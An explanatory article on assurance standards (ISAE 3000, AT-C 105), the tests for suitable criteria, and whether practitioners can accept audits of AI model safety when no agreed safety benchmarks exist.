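# Suitable criteria in assurance, and AI audits without agreed safety benchmarks

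## What an assurance engagement is and what criteria do in it

In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner gathers evidence on how something measures up against a set of criteria, then reports a conclusion that others can rely on. The familiar example is the audit of a company's annual accounts. Practitioners, most of them accountants, also give assurance on greenhouse gas emissions, computer security, and an organisation's compliance with laws or contracts. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023, 73% obtained outside assurance on at least part of it, according to a Center for Audit Quality count cited in the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

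Assurance has recently extended to artificial intelligence. In October 2026 the AICPA, the US professional body for certified public accountants, joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer an "assurance certification" for AI systems and agents. Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of such systems.

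All assurance depends on criteria. Companies and their auditors have shared accounting rules for decades, but there are no comparable agreed benchmarks yet for the safety of AI systems. It is therefore unclear what an auditor of an AI system may conclude, or whether the auditor should take on the work at all.

### The governing texts

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for professional accountants, issued the international standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), in December 2013 for reports dated on or after 15 December 2015. It covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information, for which the IAASB has separate standards, so it applies to assurance on AI systems. The same document includes a general framework that describes what all assurance engagements, including audits of accounts, have in common. Britain's audit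 regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has its own edition, *ISAE (UK) 3000 (July 2020)* (2020), which keeps the IAASB's text and adds material, mainly on ethics.

The American counterpart is AT-C section 105, *Concepts Common to All Attestation Engagements* ("attestation" is the American term for this kind of work). The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board issued it in April 2016 as part of SSAE No. 18, for reports dated on or after 1 May 2017. The board based it on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Issuance of attestation standards completes clarity project* (2016), so the two texts share most of their concepts. American practitioners always apply AT-C 105 with a second section, which depends on the level of service, and sometimes with a third, which depends on the subject. The subject sections cover topics such as financial forecasts and controls at service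 companies, but not AI. In February 2026 the board proposed a general revision that would take effect in June 2029, and its new subject sections don't cover AI either. According to the AICPA (2026), the standards apply to engagements outside the rules of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies.

### The five elements, in an audit of accounts

According to the IAASB, every assurance engagement has five elements: a relationship between three parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence, and a written report. An invented example shows how they fit together. A furniture company ends its year with 10,000 unsold chairs. Each cost €40 to make, but a competitor has since driven prices down, and the company can now expect only €30 a chair after selling costs.

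The three parties are the responsible party, the intended users and the practitioner. Here the responsible party is the company, whose directors answer for its accounts, the intended users are its shareholders and lenders, and the practitioner is the audit firm. The responsible party may be one of the users but not the only one, because the purpose is to give somebody else confidence. *Structuring Assurance Engagements*, guidance from the ICAEW, the English institute of chartered accountants, warns that the practitioner may be unable to tell whether the criteria suit the users' needs unless the users are a reasonably definable group, such as "investors". A report on an AI model that the developer puts on its website for anyone to read has this problem.

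The subject matter is the company's real financial position, performance and cash flows. The financial statements are the information the company produces by applying accounting rules to that reality. The IAASB calls the first "underlying subject matter" and the second "subject matter information", and a practitioner can reach a conclusion about either.

The accounting rules are the criteria. American public companies use the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, as the audit firm Linford & Co notes, and companies in many other countries use the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Under IFRS, a company values its stock at cost or at what it expects to get from selling it, whichever is lower, so the chairs belong in the accounts at €300,000. The IAASB defines a misstatement as a difference between the reported information and the proper measurement under the criteria. If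 the directors have entered €400,000, the accounts contain a misstatement of €100,000.

Without the rule, there would be no error. The directors might believe that prices will recover and the auditor might doubt it, but neither would be wrong. Any conclusion would then be, in the IAASB's words, "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". The IAASB therefore requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

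The auditor watches the company count its chairs, checks the €40 against invoices and the €30 against sales after the year's end, and redoes the multiplication. Such evidence is usually persuasive but not conclusive. The auditor then writes a report giving the opinion that the statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position in accordance with the named rules. "Material" means large or important enough to influence the users' decisions. A misstatement of €100,000 could prevent the auditor from giving that opinion on a small workshop but would not affect the opinion on a multinational.

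### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assurance comes at two levels. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion positively, for example that in their opinion the company has complied with the law. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion negatively, for example that, based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company has not complied. American practitioners call a reasonable assurance engagement an examination and a limited assurance engagement a review (CAMICO, *Definitions of terms relevant to attestation engagements*).

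Limited and reasonable assurance differ in the evidence the practitioner gathers. For limited assurance on the furniture company's stock, a practitioner might question the managers, compare the figure with last year's and follow up anything odd, without visiting the warehouse. The report must summarise the procedures and warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. The IAASB says limited assurance can fall anywhere from just above "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable, and that practitioners ordinarily cannot quantify it. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test samples and rely on judgement.

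Two of the board's rules on levels of assurance apply directly to AI. First, where a wrong conclusion would have very grave consequences for users, only reasonable assurance may be meaningful to them. A report on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon seems to be such a case. Second, the level of assurance does not affect whether criteria are suitable, so criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. A practitioner who lacks a proper measure of AI safety therefore cannot solve the problem by offering limited assurance, which requires less evidence but does not change what counts as a misstatement.

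### Checking a statement and measuring directly

Engagements also differ in who does the measuring. Suppose an AI developer tests its chatbot with 1,000 requests for help in building weapons, and publishes a statement that the chatbot gave such help in 20 cases, or 2%. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, the practitioner checks that statement, including whether the developer tested the same version of the chatbot that it released, and whether its staff followed the procedure they describe and counted correctly. In a direct engagement, the developer need not make a statement. The practitioner runs the test, or has specialists run it, and reports the result and a conclusion.

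Direct engagements came late to the American standards. The AICPA (2020) introduced them with SSAE No. 21, which removed the requirement that the responsible party measure the subject matter itself. The Journal of Accountancy reported that Tracy Harding, then chair of the Auditing Standards Board, expected the new service to be useful because non-financial subject matters were growing in number and complexity. AI seems to be one of these subject matters. But the ICAEW sees little point in an assurance engagement when the managers themselves do not know whether the subject matter meets its objectives, and an AI developer may well not know this about its own model.

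In a direct engagement, the practitioner remains independent of the developer and the model, but not of the figures, because the practitioner produced them. In some direct engagements, the practitioner also selects or even develops the criteria. The IAASB accepts this if the practitioner gathers evidence as thoroughly as in an attestation engagement, and it includes error in the practitioner's own measurement among the risks of the work.

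### Criteria, auditing standards, benchmarks and thresholds

Debates on AI audits often conflate four things. Financial auditing has separate names for the first two. The company must follow accounting principles, which determine what its accounts must look like, and the auditor must follow auditing standards, which determine how to check them. Accounting principles cover the treatment of the €30 chair, while auditing standards cover how many chairs the auditor should count. An auditor could follow every auditing standard and still have nothing to report if there were no accounting principles to report against.

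ISAE 3000 and AT-C 105 already set out how a practitioner should plan the work, gather evidence and report, whatever the subject. But AI has no counterpart to the accounting principles, that is, no agreed account of what a safe system must achieve. *A new frontier*, a Journal of Accountancy article on accountants as evaluators of AI, shows how easily standards for doing the work can be confused with criteria for judging the system. In it, Carrie Kostelec, who works on AI assurance at the AICPA, said that "the standards we're following have gone through due process." That is true of the attestation standards, but it doesn't settle what the criteria should be. Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's business school, asked the question that remains open: "What's the definition against which we're testing things?"

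The other two are the benchmark and the threshold. In AI research, a benchmark is a measuring instrument made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. A threshold is the score that separates acceptable from unacceptable. Emissions reporting is a closer parallel than company accounts because it involves physical instruments and, in some places, legal limits.

| | Company accounts | Greenhouse gas emissions | Safety of an AI system |
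|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Accounting principles, e.g. IFRS | Protocols for measuring and presenting emissions | A written requirement for the model's behaviour or the developer's controls |
| Auditing standards | International Standards on Auditing | ISAE 3000 with ISAE 3410, its supplement for emissions | ISAE 3000 or AT-C 105 |
| Measuring instrument | A stock count | A monitoring device on a chimney | A benchmark, e.g. 1,000 test requests and a scoring rule |
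| Threshold | None for the accounts as a whole | A legal limit, where there is one | The highest score at which the developer may release the model |

For the chatbot that helped in 2% of cases, the benchmark provides the figure but not a verdict. The chatbot passes if the threshold is 5% and fails if it is 1%. The figure also depends on the scoring rule. If partial help counts as help, the 20 cases might become 60. "The model must be acceptably safe" can't serve as a criterion because it specifies none of the things a criterion needs: the property being assessed, the instrument, how to use it and, where users want a verdict, the threshold.

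The accounts column has no threshold because an audit opinion does not certify that a company is financially healthy. A company that loses money every year can receive a clean opinion if its accounts report the losses properly. Likewise, if the developer of a dangerous chatbot publishes an accurate statement of the chatbot's bad test results, a practitioner can give a clean conclusion on the statement, and a careless reader may mistake this for a conclusion that the chatbot is safe.

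Accountants and AI researchers use the word "benchmark" differently. The IAASB defines criteria as "the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate" the subject matter, and CAMICO gives nearly the same wording for the American standards. For an accountant, a benchmark is therefore the full standard the subject matter is judged against, including the pass mark if there is one. AI researchers use the word for a test set, so an AI field may have hundreds of benchmarks but none that an accountant would count as criteria.

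### Other work that goes by the name of "AI audit"

Consulting uses similar methods to assurance but has a different purpose. A consultant finds facts, weighs alternatives and recommends what to do, generally for the client's use alone, and agrees the scope with the client. An assurance practitioner writes for third parties and must decide independently what evidence the conclusion needs. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out specified checks and reports the findings without a conclusion. Such engagements also fall outside the IAASB's definition of assurance, although the American standards count them as attestation.

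Red-teaming and model evaluation come from computer security and machine learning. A red team attacks a system to find out how it fails and lists the failures it finds. It needs no criteria, and an empty list is hard to interpret because the system may be robust or the team may be weak. In a model evaluation, testers run a model on a set of tasks and report scores, as the chatbot's developer did. Either can provide evidence for an assurance engagement. The practitioner may bring in red-teamers or evaluators as experts, but under ISAE 3000 the practitioner alone is responsible for the conclusion and may not suggest in the report that the experts share that responsibility.

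"AI audit" can mean any of these. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, a company that makes accounting and auditing software, told the Journal of Accountancy that she prefers "assurance over AI" because "AI audit" also suggests an auditor who uses AI. Caseware itself writes "evaluation report" because "assurance" is often a regulated term. Other firms use "assurance" more freely. KPMG announced AI assurance services that include formal attestation against defined standards, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*. The services also include risk assessments and hands-on testing of models, according to Accounting Today's *Tech news*.

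In a report that gives no assurance, practitioners who work under the IAASB's framework must avoid using the words "assurance", "audit" and "review" inappropriately, and anything else that a reader could mistake for an assurance conclusion. A company that tests AI models without claiming to follow the framework has no such duty, so a report's contents are a better guide than its title to whether it gives assurance. A report under ISAE 3000 must identify the criteria, the level of assurance and the standard that the practitioner followed, describe any significant limits of the measurement, summarise the work, and state a conclusion in the positive or negative form used for that level of assurance.

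## The tests that make criteria suitable, and what measurable means

Criteria that are clearly named in a report may still be too vague or slanted to support a conclusion. The IAASB therefore tells practitioners to check, before they accept an engagement, that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that the intended users will have access to them. American practitioners use four characteristics, including measurability, which is nearly the same as the IAASB's reliability.

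### The five characteristics and the duty of availability

Suppose a bus company publishes a yearly punctuality report and hires a practitioner to check it. The company counts a bus as on time if it leaves a stop no more than five minutes after its scheduled time.

The IAASB defines criteria as relevant if the resulting information helps the intended users make decisions. If the company timed its buses only as they left the depot, its figures could be exact but useless to passengers, who wait further along the route.

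Criteria are complete if the resulting information leaves out nothing likely to affect the users' decisions. If a bus company's punctuality criteria ignored cancelled buses, the company could raise its score by cancelling every bus that was running late. Completeness can also extend to presentation. For example, the criteria might require a separate figure for each route, so that a good average doesn't hide very poor punctuality on one of them.

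Reliable criteria allow "reasonably consistent measurement or evaluation" when different practitioners use them in similar circumstances. Unlike the five-minute rule, a rule that buses must run "without unreasonable delay" is not reliable, because one practitioner would accept a ten-minute delay in heavy rain and another wouldn't. The IAASB separately states that suitable criteria cannot be vague descriptions of expectations or judgements of an individual's experiences, such as an inspector's feeling that the service was good.

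Criteria can be reliable in this sense and still produce inaccurate results. If the criteria require everyone to use the company's roadside clocks, and the clocks run three minutes slow, all practitioners will agree on a figure that makes the company's performance look better than it was. Neutrality, which means that the resulting information is free from bias, rules out the slow clocks. It also prevents the criteria from letting the company leave out delays "caused by others" and decide for itself which those are. But none of the five characteristics is called accuracy or validity, so a practitioner has to rely mainly on relevance to exclude criteria that consistently measure the wrong thing.

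Understandable criteria produce information that the users can understand. A "schedule adherence index of 0.83" may mean something to a transport planner but not to a passenger. In its guidance on criteria, the ICAEW also wants conclusions that are "not subject to significantly different interpretations".

Besides being suitable, criteria must be available to the report's readers. A passenger who reads that 91% of buses were on time needs the five-minute rule to know whether a bus nine minutes late counted. The company can publish its criteria or set them out in its own report, or the practitioner can include them in the assurance report. Some criteria need no explanation because they are available "by general understanding", and the IAASB gives hours and minutes as an example. When criteria are private, such as the terms of a contract, the IAASB requires a statement that alerts readers.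 Under the stricter American rule, the practitioner should restrict the report to people who have access to the criteria.

### The American list and its revision

Secureframe, which sells compliance software, lists the AICPA's four attributes as relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. The same four appear in the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*. That standard is the predecessor of AT-C 105, and the PCAOB keeps it in force for engagements under its own rules. Its definitions differ in some respects from the international ones.

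| ISAE 3000 | AT 101 |
|---|---|
| Relevance: the information helps the intended users decide | Relevance: the criteria are relevant to the subject matter |
| Completeness: the information omits nothing likely to affect the users' decisions | Completeness: the criteria omit no relevant factor that would alter a conclusion about the subject matter |
| Reliability: different practitioners can measure or evaluate reasonably consistently | Measurability: the criteria permit reasonably consistent measurements, "qualitative or quantitative" |
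| Neutrality: the information is free from bias | Objectivity: the criteria are free from bias |
| Understandability: the intended users can understand the information | No separate attribute |
| Separate duty to make the criteria available | Separate duty to make the criteria available |

The two versions of relevance can lead to different answers. If the bus company announces that its report covers only departures from the depot, timing buses at the depot is relevant to the subject matter and passes the test in AT 101. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner must still ask whether the result helps the passengers. When an engagement covers only part of a larger subject, the IAASB suggests asking whether the company is leaving out more significant activities with worse results.

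The AICPA's 2026 revision of the attestation standards has not changed the American list so far. The AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) records 23 responses by the 30 June deadline. The Auditing Standards Board discussed them in August but had not issued a final standard by 22 August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026). The June 2029 start date depends on the board issuing a final text by 30 June 2027.

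The attributes of criteria do not seem to be a main focus of the revision. In the AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026), the board's questions on AT-C 105 cover the resources practitioners use, where to put the rules on documentation, and any other observations. In answer to the last question, the accounting firm RSM asked when a practitioner should describe something as "in accordance with" criteria and when as "based on" them. RSM suggested reserving "in accordance with" for criteria the responsible party is expected to follow.

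### What measurable means

To be measurable under AT 101, criteria must be precise enough for competent people using the same criterion to "ordinarily" obtain "materially similar measurements". If the criteria are too subjective or vague for that, a practitioner should not perform the engagement.

The wording allows some disagreement. The test applies only to competent people, so an accounting rule can be measurable even if a layman would apply it wrongly. "Materially similar" allows for differences too small to matter to users. If one practitioner finds that 91.2% of buses were on time and another finds 91.5%, the five-minute rule is measurable. "Ordinarily" allows for the occasional hard case, such as a bus that broke down between two stops. The PCAOB accepts that practitioners will not always reach the same conclusion, because the work often requires considerable professional judgement.

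People who use different criteria may properly get different results. The IAASB and the PCAOB both give the example of customer satisfaction. One company might count complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases within three months. A shop that settles every complaint but never sees those customers again would do well on the first criterion and badly on the second, yet both could be suitable. Measurability requires practitioners to get similar results once somebody has chosen a criterion, even if people disagree about what customer satisfaction is. By the same reasoning, an auditor of an AI system needs a criterion that other auditors would apply in the same way and that gives the users what they need, but doesn't need a universally accepted definition of safety.

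Measurements also do not have to be numbers. Two practitioners with the same file would almost always agree on whether the statement "A named executive approved the release in writing before it happened" is true. Asking them to "rate the model's safety from 1 to 10" would produce a number, but one practitioner's 6 may be the other's 8. The IAASB's examples of possible subject matters include the effectiveness of a company's audit committee and the fitness for purpose of a software package.

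Materiality is harder to judge for qualitative subjects. A practitioner can compare a €100,000 error with a company's profits, but there is no such comparison for a misleading sentence about working conditions. The Accountant reported that an AICPA working group wrote a discussion paper on this problem, and that the subjects practitioners may be unable to measure numerically include fair labour practices and employee education.

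How much consistency is reasonable depends on the subject. The PCAOB expects a wider range of reasonable estimates for "soft information", such as forecasts, than for hard data, such as the past return on a defined portfolio of investments. Under both AT 101 and ISAE 3000, the level of assurance does not affect whether criteria are suitable, so criteria that are too vague for an examination are also too vague for a review.

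### Conflicts between the characteristics

The most common conflict is between relevance and measurability. One of the ICAEW's examples of a less formal criterion is the number of times a committee should meet in a year. Meetings are easy to count, but a committee may meet every month and achieve nothing. "The committee oversees risk effectively" is closer to what investors want to know, but much harder to apply consistently. A practitioner can often make it easier to apply by breaking it into parts, such as whether the committee received the risk reports, challenged them and followed up its decisions. However, the list may leave out something that matters, making the criteria less complete.

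Completeness can also conflict with understandability. Criteria that cover every possible cause of a late bus could run to 200 pages, which few passengers would read.

The IAASB leaves the relative importance of the characteristics to the practitioner's professional judgement. A practitioner can therefore accept somewhat less precision in return for more relevance, but cannot drop a characteristic entirely, because the IAASB requires all five and AT 101 requires "each" of its four. Suitability also depends on who the users are, so criteria written for a regulator may suit the regulator but mislead the public.

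### Who wrote the criteria

The IAASB calls criteria "established" if they come from law or regulation, or from an authorised or recognised body of experts that follows a transparent due process. It presumes that such criteria are suitable if they are relevant to the users' needs and nothing indicates otherwise. This presumption doesn't cover criteria from other sources, such as those a group developed without due process, those published in scholarly journals and those developed for sale. A safety test from a research paper is therefore not an established criterion, even if many laboratories use it.

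Due process replaces some of the practitioner's own checking. When a body publishes a draft and invites comments, users can point out omissions and competitors can object to bias, so the practitioner has less reason to suspect either. An organisation that writes its own criteria has an interest in the result and may have faced no such criticism. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised) to Sustainability* (2021) calls these "entity developed criteria" and warns that management has more opportunity for bias when companies use them alongside or instead of criteria from published frameworks.

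Criteria that an entity develops itself can be suitable, but the practitioner has to test them against each characteristic and should decline the engagement if they fail, as the Journal of Accountancy explained when the rules in AT 101 were new. Under ISAE 3000, criteria designed for one engagement are unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads the intended users. The IAASB considers it desirable for those users, or the party that hires the practitioner, to acknowledge that the criteria suit their purposes. AT 101 treats criteria from an industry association that skips due process the same way as criteria a client writes for itself, so safety rules agreed privately among AI developers would need to be tested against each characteristic too.

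The American presumption is stronger for some bodies. Practitioners use the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) to report on companies' controls over information and systems. These criteria came from an AICPA committee that released them for public comment. Because the AICPA's council has designated that committee, its criteria are suitable "by definition" under AT-C 105.

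Even these criteria leave much for the company to decide. Many include the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", and in the common SOC 2 report on a service company's controls, those objectives come largely from the company's promises to its customers. The availability category, which concerns whether systems are accessible, sets no minimum level of performance. One company may promise that its service will work 99% of the time and another 99.99%, and both can satisfy the same established criteria.

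Professional bodies do not always agree on which criteria are suitable. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the American standard specifically accepted the criteria of COSO, a committee of professional organisations, for evaluating internal control over financial reporting. The ICAEW writes that neither the COSO framework nor ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard on information security, is suitable for assurance on its own. It wants ISO/IEC 27001 converted into control objectives specific to the organisation. The two positions may differ partly because the American one concerns control over financial reporting, which is a narrower subject than control in general.

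Laws can also be too vague to serve as criteria, even though they are presumed suitable. The ICAEW's test is whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under the law. If so, the managers must write down how they have interpreted the law, and the practitioner reports against both the law and the interpretation. This makes the measurement more consistent, but it also lets the organisation being examined help write the criteria.

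### Three candidate criteria for an AI model

Suppose that a government agency must decide whether to allow the release of a new AI model, and wants an assurance report on the model's safety. The developer has published a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. The practitioner considers three possible criteria:

- The model poses no unreasonable catastrophic risk.
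- The model gives a harmful answer to under 1% of a specified test set, graded by a specified rubric (a set of scoring instructions).
- The developer ran the tests its framework lists before release.

| Test | No unreasonable catastrophic risk | Under 1% harmful answers | Ran the listed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Yes | In part | Only indirectly |
| Completeness | Impossible to check | No | No |
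| Reliability or measurability | No | Yes, if the test conditions are fixed | Yes, if the list is specific |
| Neutrality | No | Depends on who chose the questions | Doubtful |
| Understandability | No | Yes, with an explanation | Yes, with a warning |
| Availability | Yes | Difficult if the questions are secret | Yes, if the framework is public |

The catastrophic-risk criterion concerns what the agency wants to know, but two practitioners could agree on every fact about the model and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose both accept that its release adds one chance in 10,000 per year of an attack that kills thousands of people. One considers this reasonable in view of the model's medical uses, and the other doesn't. Neither has made a mistake, because the criterion doesn't define "catastrophic" or "unreasonable". For the same reason, a developer could leave cyberattacks out of its assessment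 without breaking any rule, or choose whichever interpretation suited it. The agency could read the criterion in the report and still not know what the practitioner had checked.

Definitions would solve only part of the problem. "Less than one chance in 100,000 per year of an event that kills more than 1,000 people" is precise, but practitioners would still need a way to estimate the probability. AT 101 allows a wider range of estimates for forecasts, but if competent estimates ran from one in 100 to one in a million, they would not be reasonably consistent. Better wording also can't satisfy the IAASB's requirement that the subject matter itself be capable of consistent measurement.

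The 1% criterion does much better on consistency, but it needs more detail because AI models can answer the same question differently each time. With 1,000 questions, a model passes if it gives at most nine harmful answers. A model with a long-run rate of exactly 1% would give ten on average and usually between seven and 13, so it would pass a little under half the time. A model with a long-run rate of 0.3% would almost always pass. The criteria should therefore state the model's version and settings, the number of runs and how to combine them. The rubric matters as much, because an instruction to mark answers as harmful "if they would worry a reasonable person" would make the criterion vague again.

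It is less clear what the agency can learn from the 1% figure. Unless the rubric weights the answers, an insult counts the same as instructions for making a nerve agent, and a model could pass with five harmful answers that are all about weapons. The test set may also leave out whole kinds of danger, such as those that arise when the model operates other software. If the developer picked the questions, it may have picked easy ones. Readers could also mistake the figure for the rate of harmful answers in ordinary use.

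Making test questions available to users creates a problem, because the developer could see them too and train the model to handle them. The score would then be weak evidence of how the model handles other questions. But if the questions stay secret, users can't examine what the score is based on. The IAASB wants criteria to be available so that users can understand how the subject matter was measured. Publishing the rubric, a description of the test set and some sample questions might therefore be enough, though the standard doesn't settle this.

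The test-list criterion is the easiest to check because the practitioner can compare the list in the framework with dated records of the tests. Some details need to be specified, such as whether "release" includes a trial with selected customers and whether the developer must test the final version of the model. If the framework requires only "appropriate testing", the practitioner has no list to check against. The main weakness is that a developer could satisfy the criterion by running every test, even if it released the model after alarming results from all of them. The developer also wrote the list, and could have made the criterion easier to satisfy by including fewer tests. A report should warn readers that satisfying the criterion does not mean the model passed the tests.

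None of the three criteria is suitable for a general conclusion that the model is safe. If the agency has a use for narrower conclusions, the test-list criterion could be suitable for a report on whether the developer kept its testing commitments, and the 1% criterion for a report on how the model performed on a particular test. Narrowing the subject doesn't help the catastrophic-risk criterion, which already fits its subject but fails because practitioners can't apply it consistently.

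### Two auditors and 100 safety frameworks

Practitioners can test measurability by experiment, unlike most of the other characteristics. For example, two auditors could separately grade the same 100 safety frameworks as "adequate" or "inadequate".

| | Second auditor: adequate | Second auditor: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor: adequate | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| First auditor: inadequate | 15 | 20 | 35 |
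| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The auditors agree on 60 of the 100 frameworks, but chance alone would produce agreement of 51.5%. If each auditor had assigned grades at random while keeping their own proportions, both would have given "adequate" in 65% × 55% = 35.75% of cases and "inadequate" in 35% × 45% = 15.75%, which add up to 51.5%.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

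kappa = (0.60 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.085 / 0.485 ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With only 100 frameworks, the estimate is rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.37, which is low even at the top.

For a developer, the result depends heavily on which auditor it hires. Of the 100 frameworks, 80 got approval from at least one of the two auditors, but only 40 got it from both. Neither ISAE 3000 nor AT 101 sets a minimum kappa or any other figure for agreement, but it is hard to argue that competent people "ordinarily" obtain similar results when they disagree on 40 of the 100. If the auditors were competent and had the same evidence, "adequate" is too vague to be a suitable criterion.

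Those conditions matter because two auditors can disagree for reasons other than a vague criterion. One may have interviewed the developers' staff while the other only read the documents. One may also know less about AI, have worked carelessly or want to please clients.

The auditors may also have set different pass marks, since the first approved 65 frameworks and the second 55, but that could explain only part of their disagreement. Despite approving fewer overall, the second auditor approved 15 frameworks that the first rejected. This could not have happened if they had ranked the frameworks in the same order and differed only in their pass marks.

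Further trials could help separate the causes of disagreement. Both auditors could work from the same file of evidence, which would rule out differences in what they saw. Each could grade the same frameworks again some months later, to check whether their own grades are consistent. They could then replace "adequate" with a list of specific conditions, such as a named person with the power to stop a release. If the same auditors then agreed much more often on the same files, the old wording probably caused the disagreement.

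Kappa can also be misleading. Suppose the two auditors had both approved 90 frameworks, each had approved five that the other rejected, and they had never both rejected one. They would agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be slightly below zero, because two people who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. An evaluator should therefore look at the whole table of decisions.

High agreement shows only that auditors are consistent. Auditors who approved every framework longer than 20 pages would have a kappa close to 1, but their approval would not be evidence of safety. Two auditors from the same firm might agree because they follow an internal manual that defines "adequate". The manual would then be the real criterion, and the engagement would fail the test of availability unless the intended users could read it.

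## How auditors decide whether to accept an engagement when criteria are missing

Suppose a developer asks an audit firm for an opinion that its AI model "is safe". The developer wants to publish the opinion and show it to hospitals, which would use the model to draft replies to patients' questions. Before testing anything, the firm must decide whether it may take the work.

### The preconditions and who checks them

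The IAASB makes the practitioner responsible for deciding whether to accept an engagement. Within the firm, that responsibility belongs to the engagement partner, who is accountable for the report. A client cannot waive the conditions for acceptance, even if it is willing to pay for a vaguer opinion.

To accept an engagement, a firm must have no reason to doubt its independence, and its team must be competent. If the firm helped design the developer's safety tests last year, it would now be reviewing its own work, which the IAASB lists as a threat to independence. The partner must also know enough about AI to accept responsibility for the conclusion, even if the firm hires experts.

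The other conditions, which the IAASB calls preconditions, concern the engagement. The practitioner judges whether they are met from preliminary knowledge of the circumstances and discussions with the parties.

| Precondition | The request for an opinion that the model "is safe" |
|---|---|
| Suitable roles and responsibilities | Met if the developer accepts responsibility for the model, preferably in writing |
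| Appropriate subject matter | Doubtful for safety in general, more plausible for one version's replies to patients |
| Suitable criteria | Not met, because "safe" has no definition |
| Criteria available to users | Not met, because there are none to publish |
| Access to evidence | Depends on whether the developer opens its model, test records and staff to the practitioner |
| Written report | Met, but a "safe" badge on the website would need the full report readily available with it |
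| Rational purpose | Doubtful |

A rational purpose means, roughly, that the engagement makes sense for the people who will rely on it. The IAASB suggests considering who chose the criteria, how much room they leave for bias, and whether the client has excluded anything and why. The practitioner should also consider whether the client wants to use the practitioner's name inappropriately. The purpose of the hospital request looks weak because the developer wants a one-word verdict for its marketing and the hospitals have had no say in what the word means.

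An engagement must meet every precondition, so excellent access to evidence cannot make up for missing criteria. Government auditors may assume that some preconditions are present because legislation usually establishes them. The IAASB lists the parties' roles, access to information, the written report and the rational purpose as examples, but not suitable criteria.

The American list is similar. According to *All About SSAE 18*, a summary by the accounting firm Weaver, AT-C 105 requires an appropriate subject matter for which someone other than the practitioner is responsible, suitable and available criteria, evidence, and a written report. Weaver lists no rational purpose requirement, so an American practitioner who distrusts the developer's motives would need other grounds for declining.

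### What the practitioner asks for, and when to refuse

When a precondition is missing, the practitioner must discuss it with the engaging party, meaning whoever is hiring the practitioner. Here that is the developer. The IAASB doesn't prescribe the questions, but in this case the practitioner would need to know:

- which version of the model the opinion would cover, and with which safeguards switched on
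- whether "safe" refers to replies to patients or to anything a user might do with the model
- what counts as harm, and how to measure it
- what result would show that the model is not safe

The last question is probably the most useful, because a developer that cannot describe a result that would disprove its claim doesn't yet have a criterion.

The Journal of Accountancy reported that Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware calls this stage "scope negotiation". She said the vendor first works out its risks and what it is trying to guard against, which later helps determine the criteria. Richard Jackson of the audit firm EY said that auditors look to published frameworks but need to supplement them, because people tolerate less error in heart surgery than in booking a holiday. This approach is sensible, but the practitioner ends up negotiating the test with the party that has to pass it. A developer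 could steer the discussion towards the risks it has handled well. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner can guard against this by asking what the users need and why the developer wants to leave something out.

If the developer says only that its model is "safe by industry standards" and will not be more specific, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement. Offering limited assurance would not help, because it requires criteria of the same quality. Calling the work consulting would not help either, because the IAASB treats any service that meets the definition of assurance as assurance. The IAASB also rejects softer wording, such as "in substantial compliance with" a set of requirements, because it says such wording may mislead users.

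The practitioner must also refuse the engagement if the developer's restrictions would make it impossible to reach a conclusion. For example, if the developer agreed on precise criteria but would not let anyone run the model or see the test records, the practitioner could not accept the engagement and then report that no conclusion was possible.

### When the law compels acceptance

The IAASB makes an exception when law or regulation requires a practitioner to accept an engagement that lacks the preconditions. The engagement then does not comply with the IAASB's standards, and the report may not refer to those standards.

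If a parliament orders its national audit office to report each year on whether the government's AI models "are safe", without defining the word, the office cannot refuse. It can describe what it examined and found, and the law may oblige it to give a verdict, but the IAASB forbids it to say that it followed ISAE 3000. The IAASB does not require the report to explain this omission, so readers could easily miss its significance.

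The exception seems narrow, because a law may require a developer to obtain an audit without requiring any particular firm to perform it. A private firm could still decline, and ISAE 3000 would require it to do so if the criteria were unsuitable. The developer would then need to find suitable criteria or hire someone who doesn't work under the IAASB's rules. This could matter for laws that require AI audits, such as the one in Illinois.

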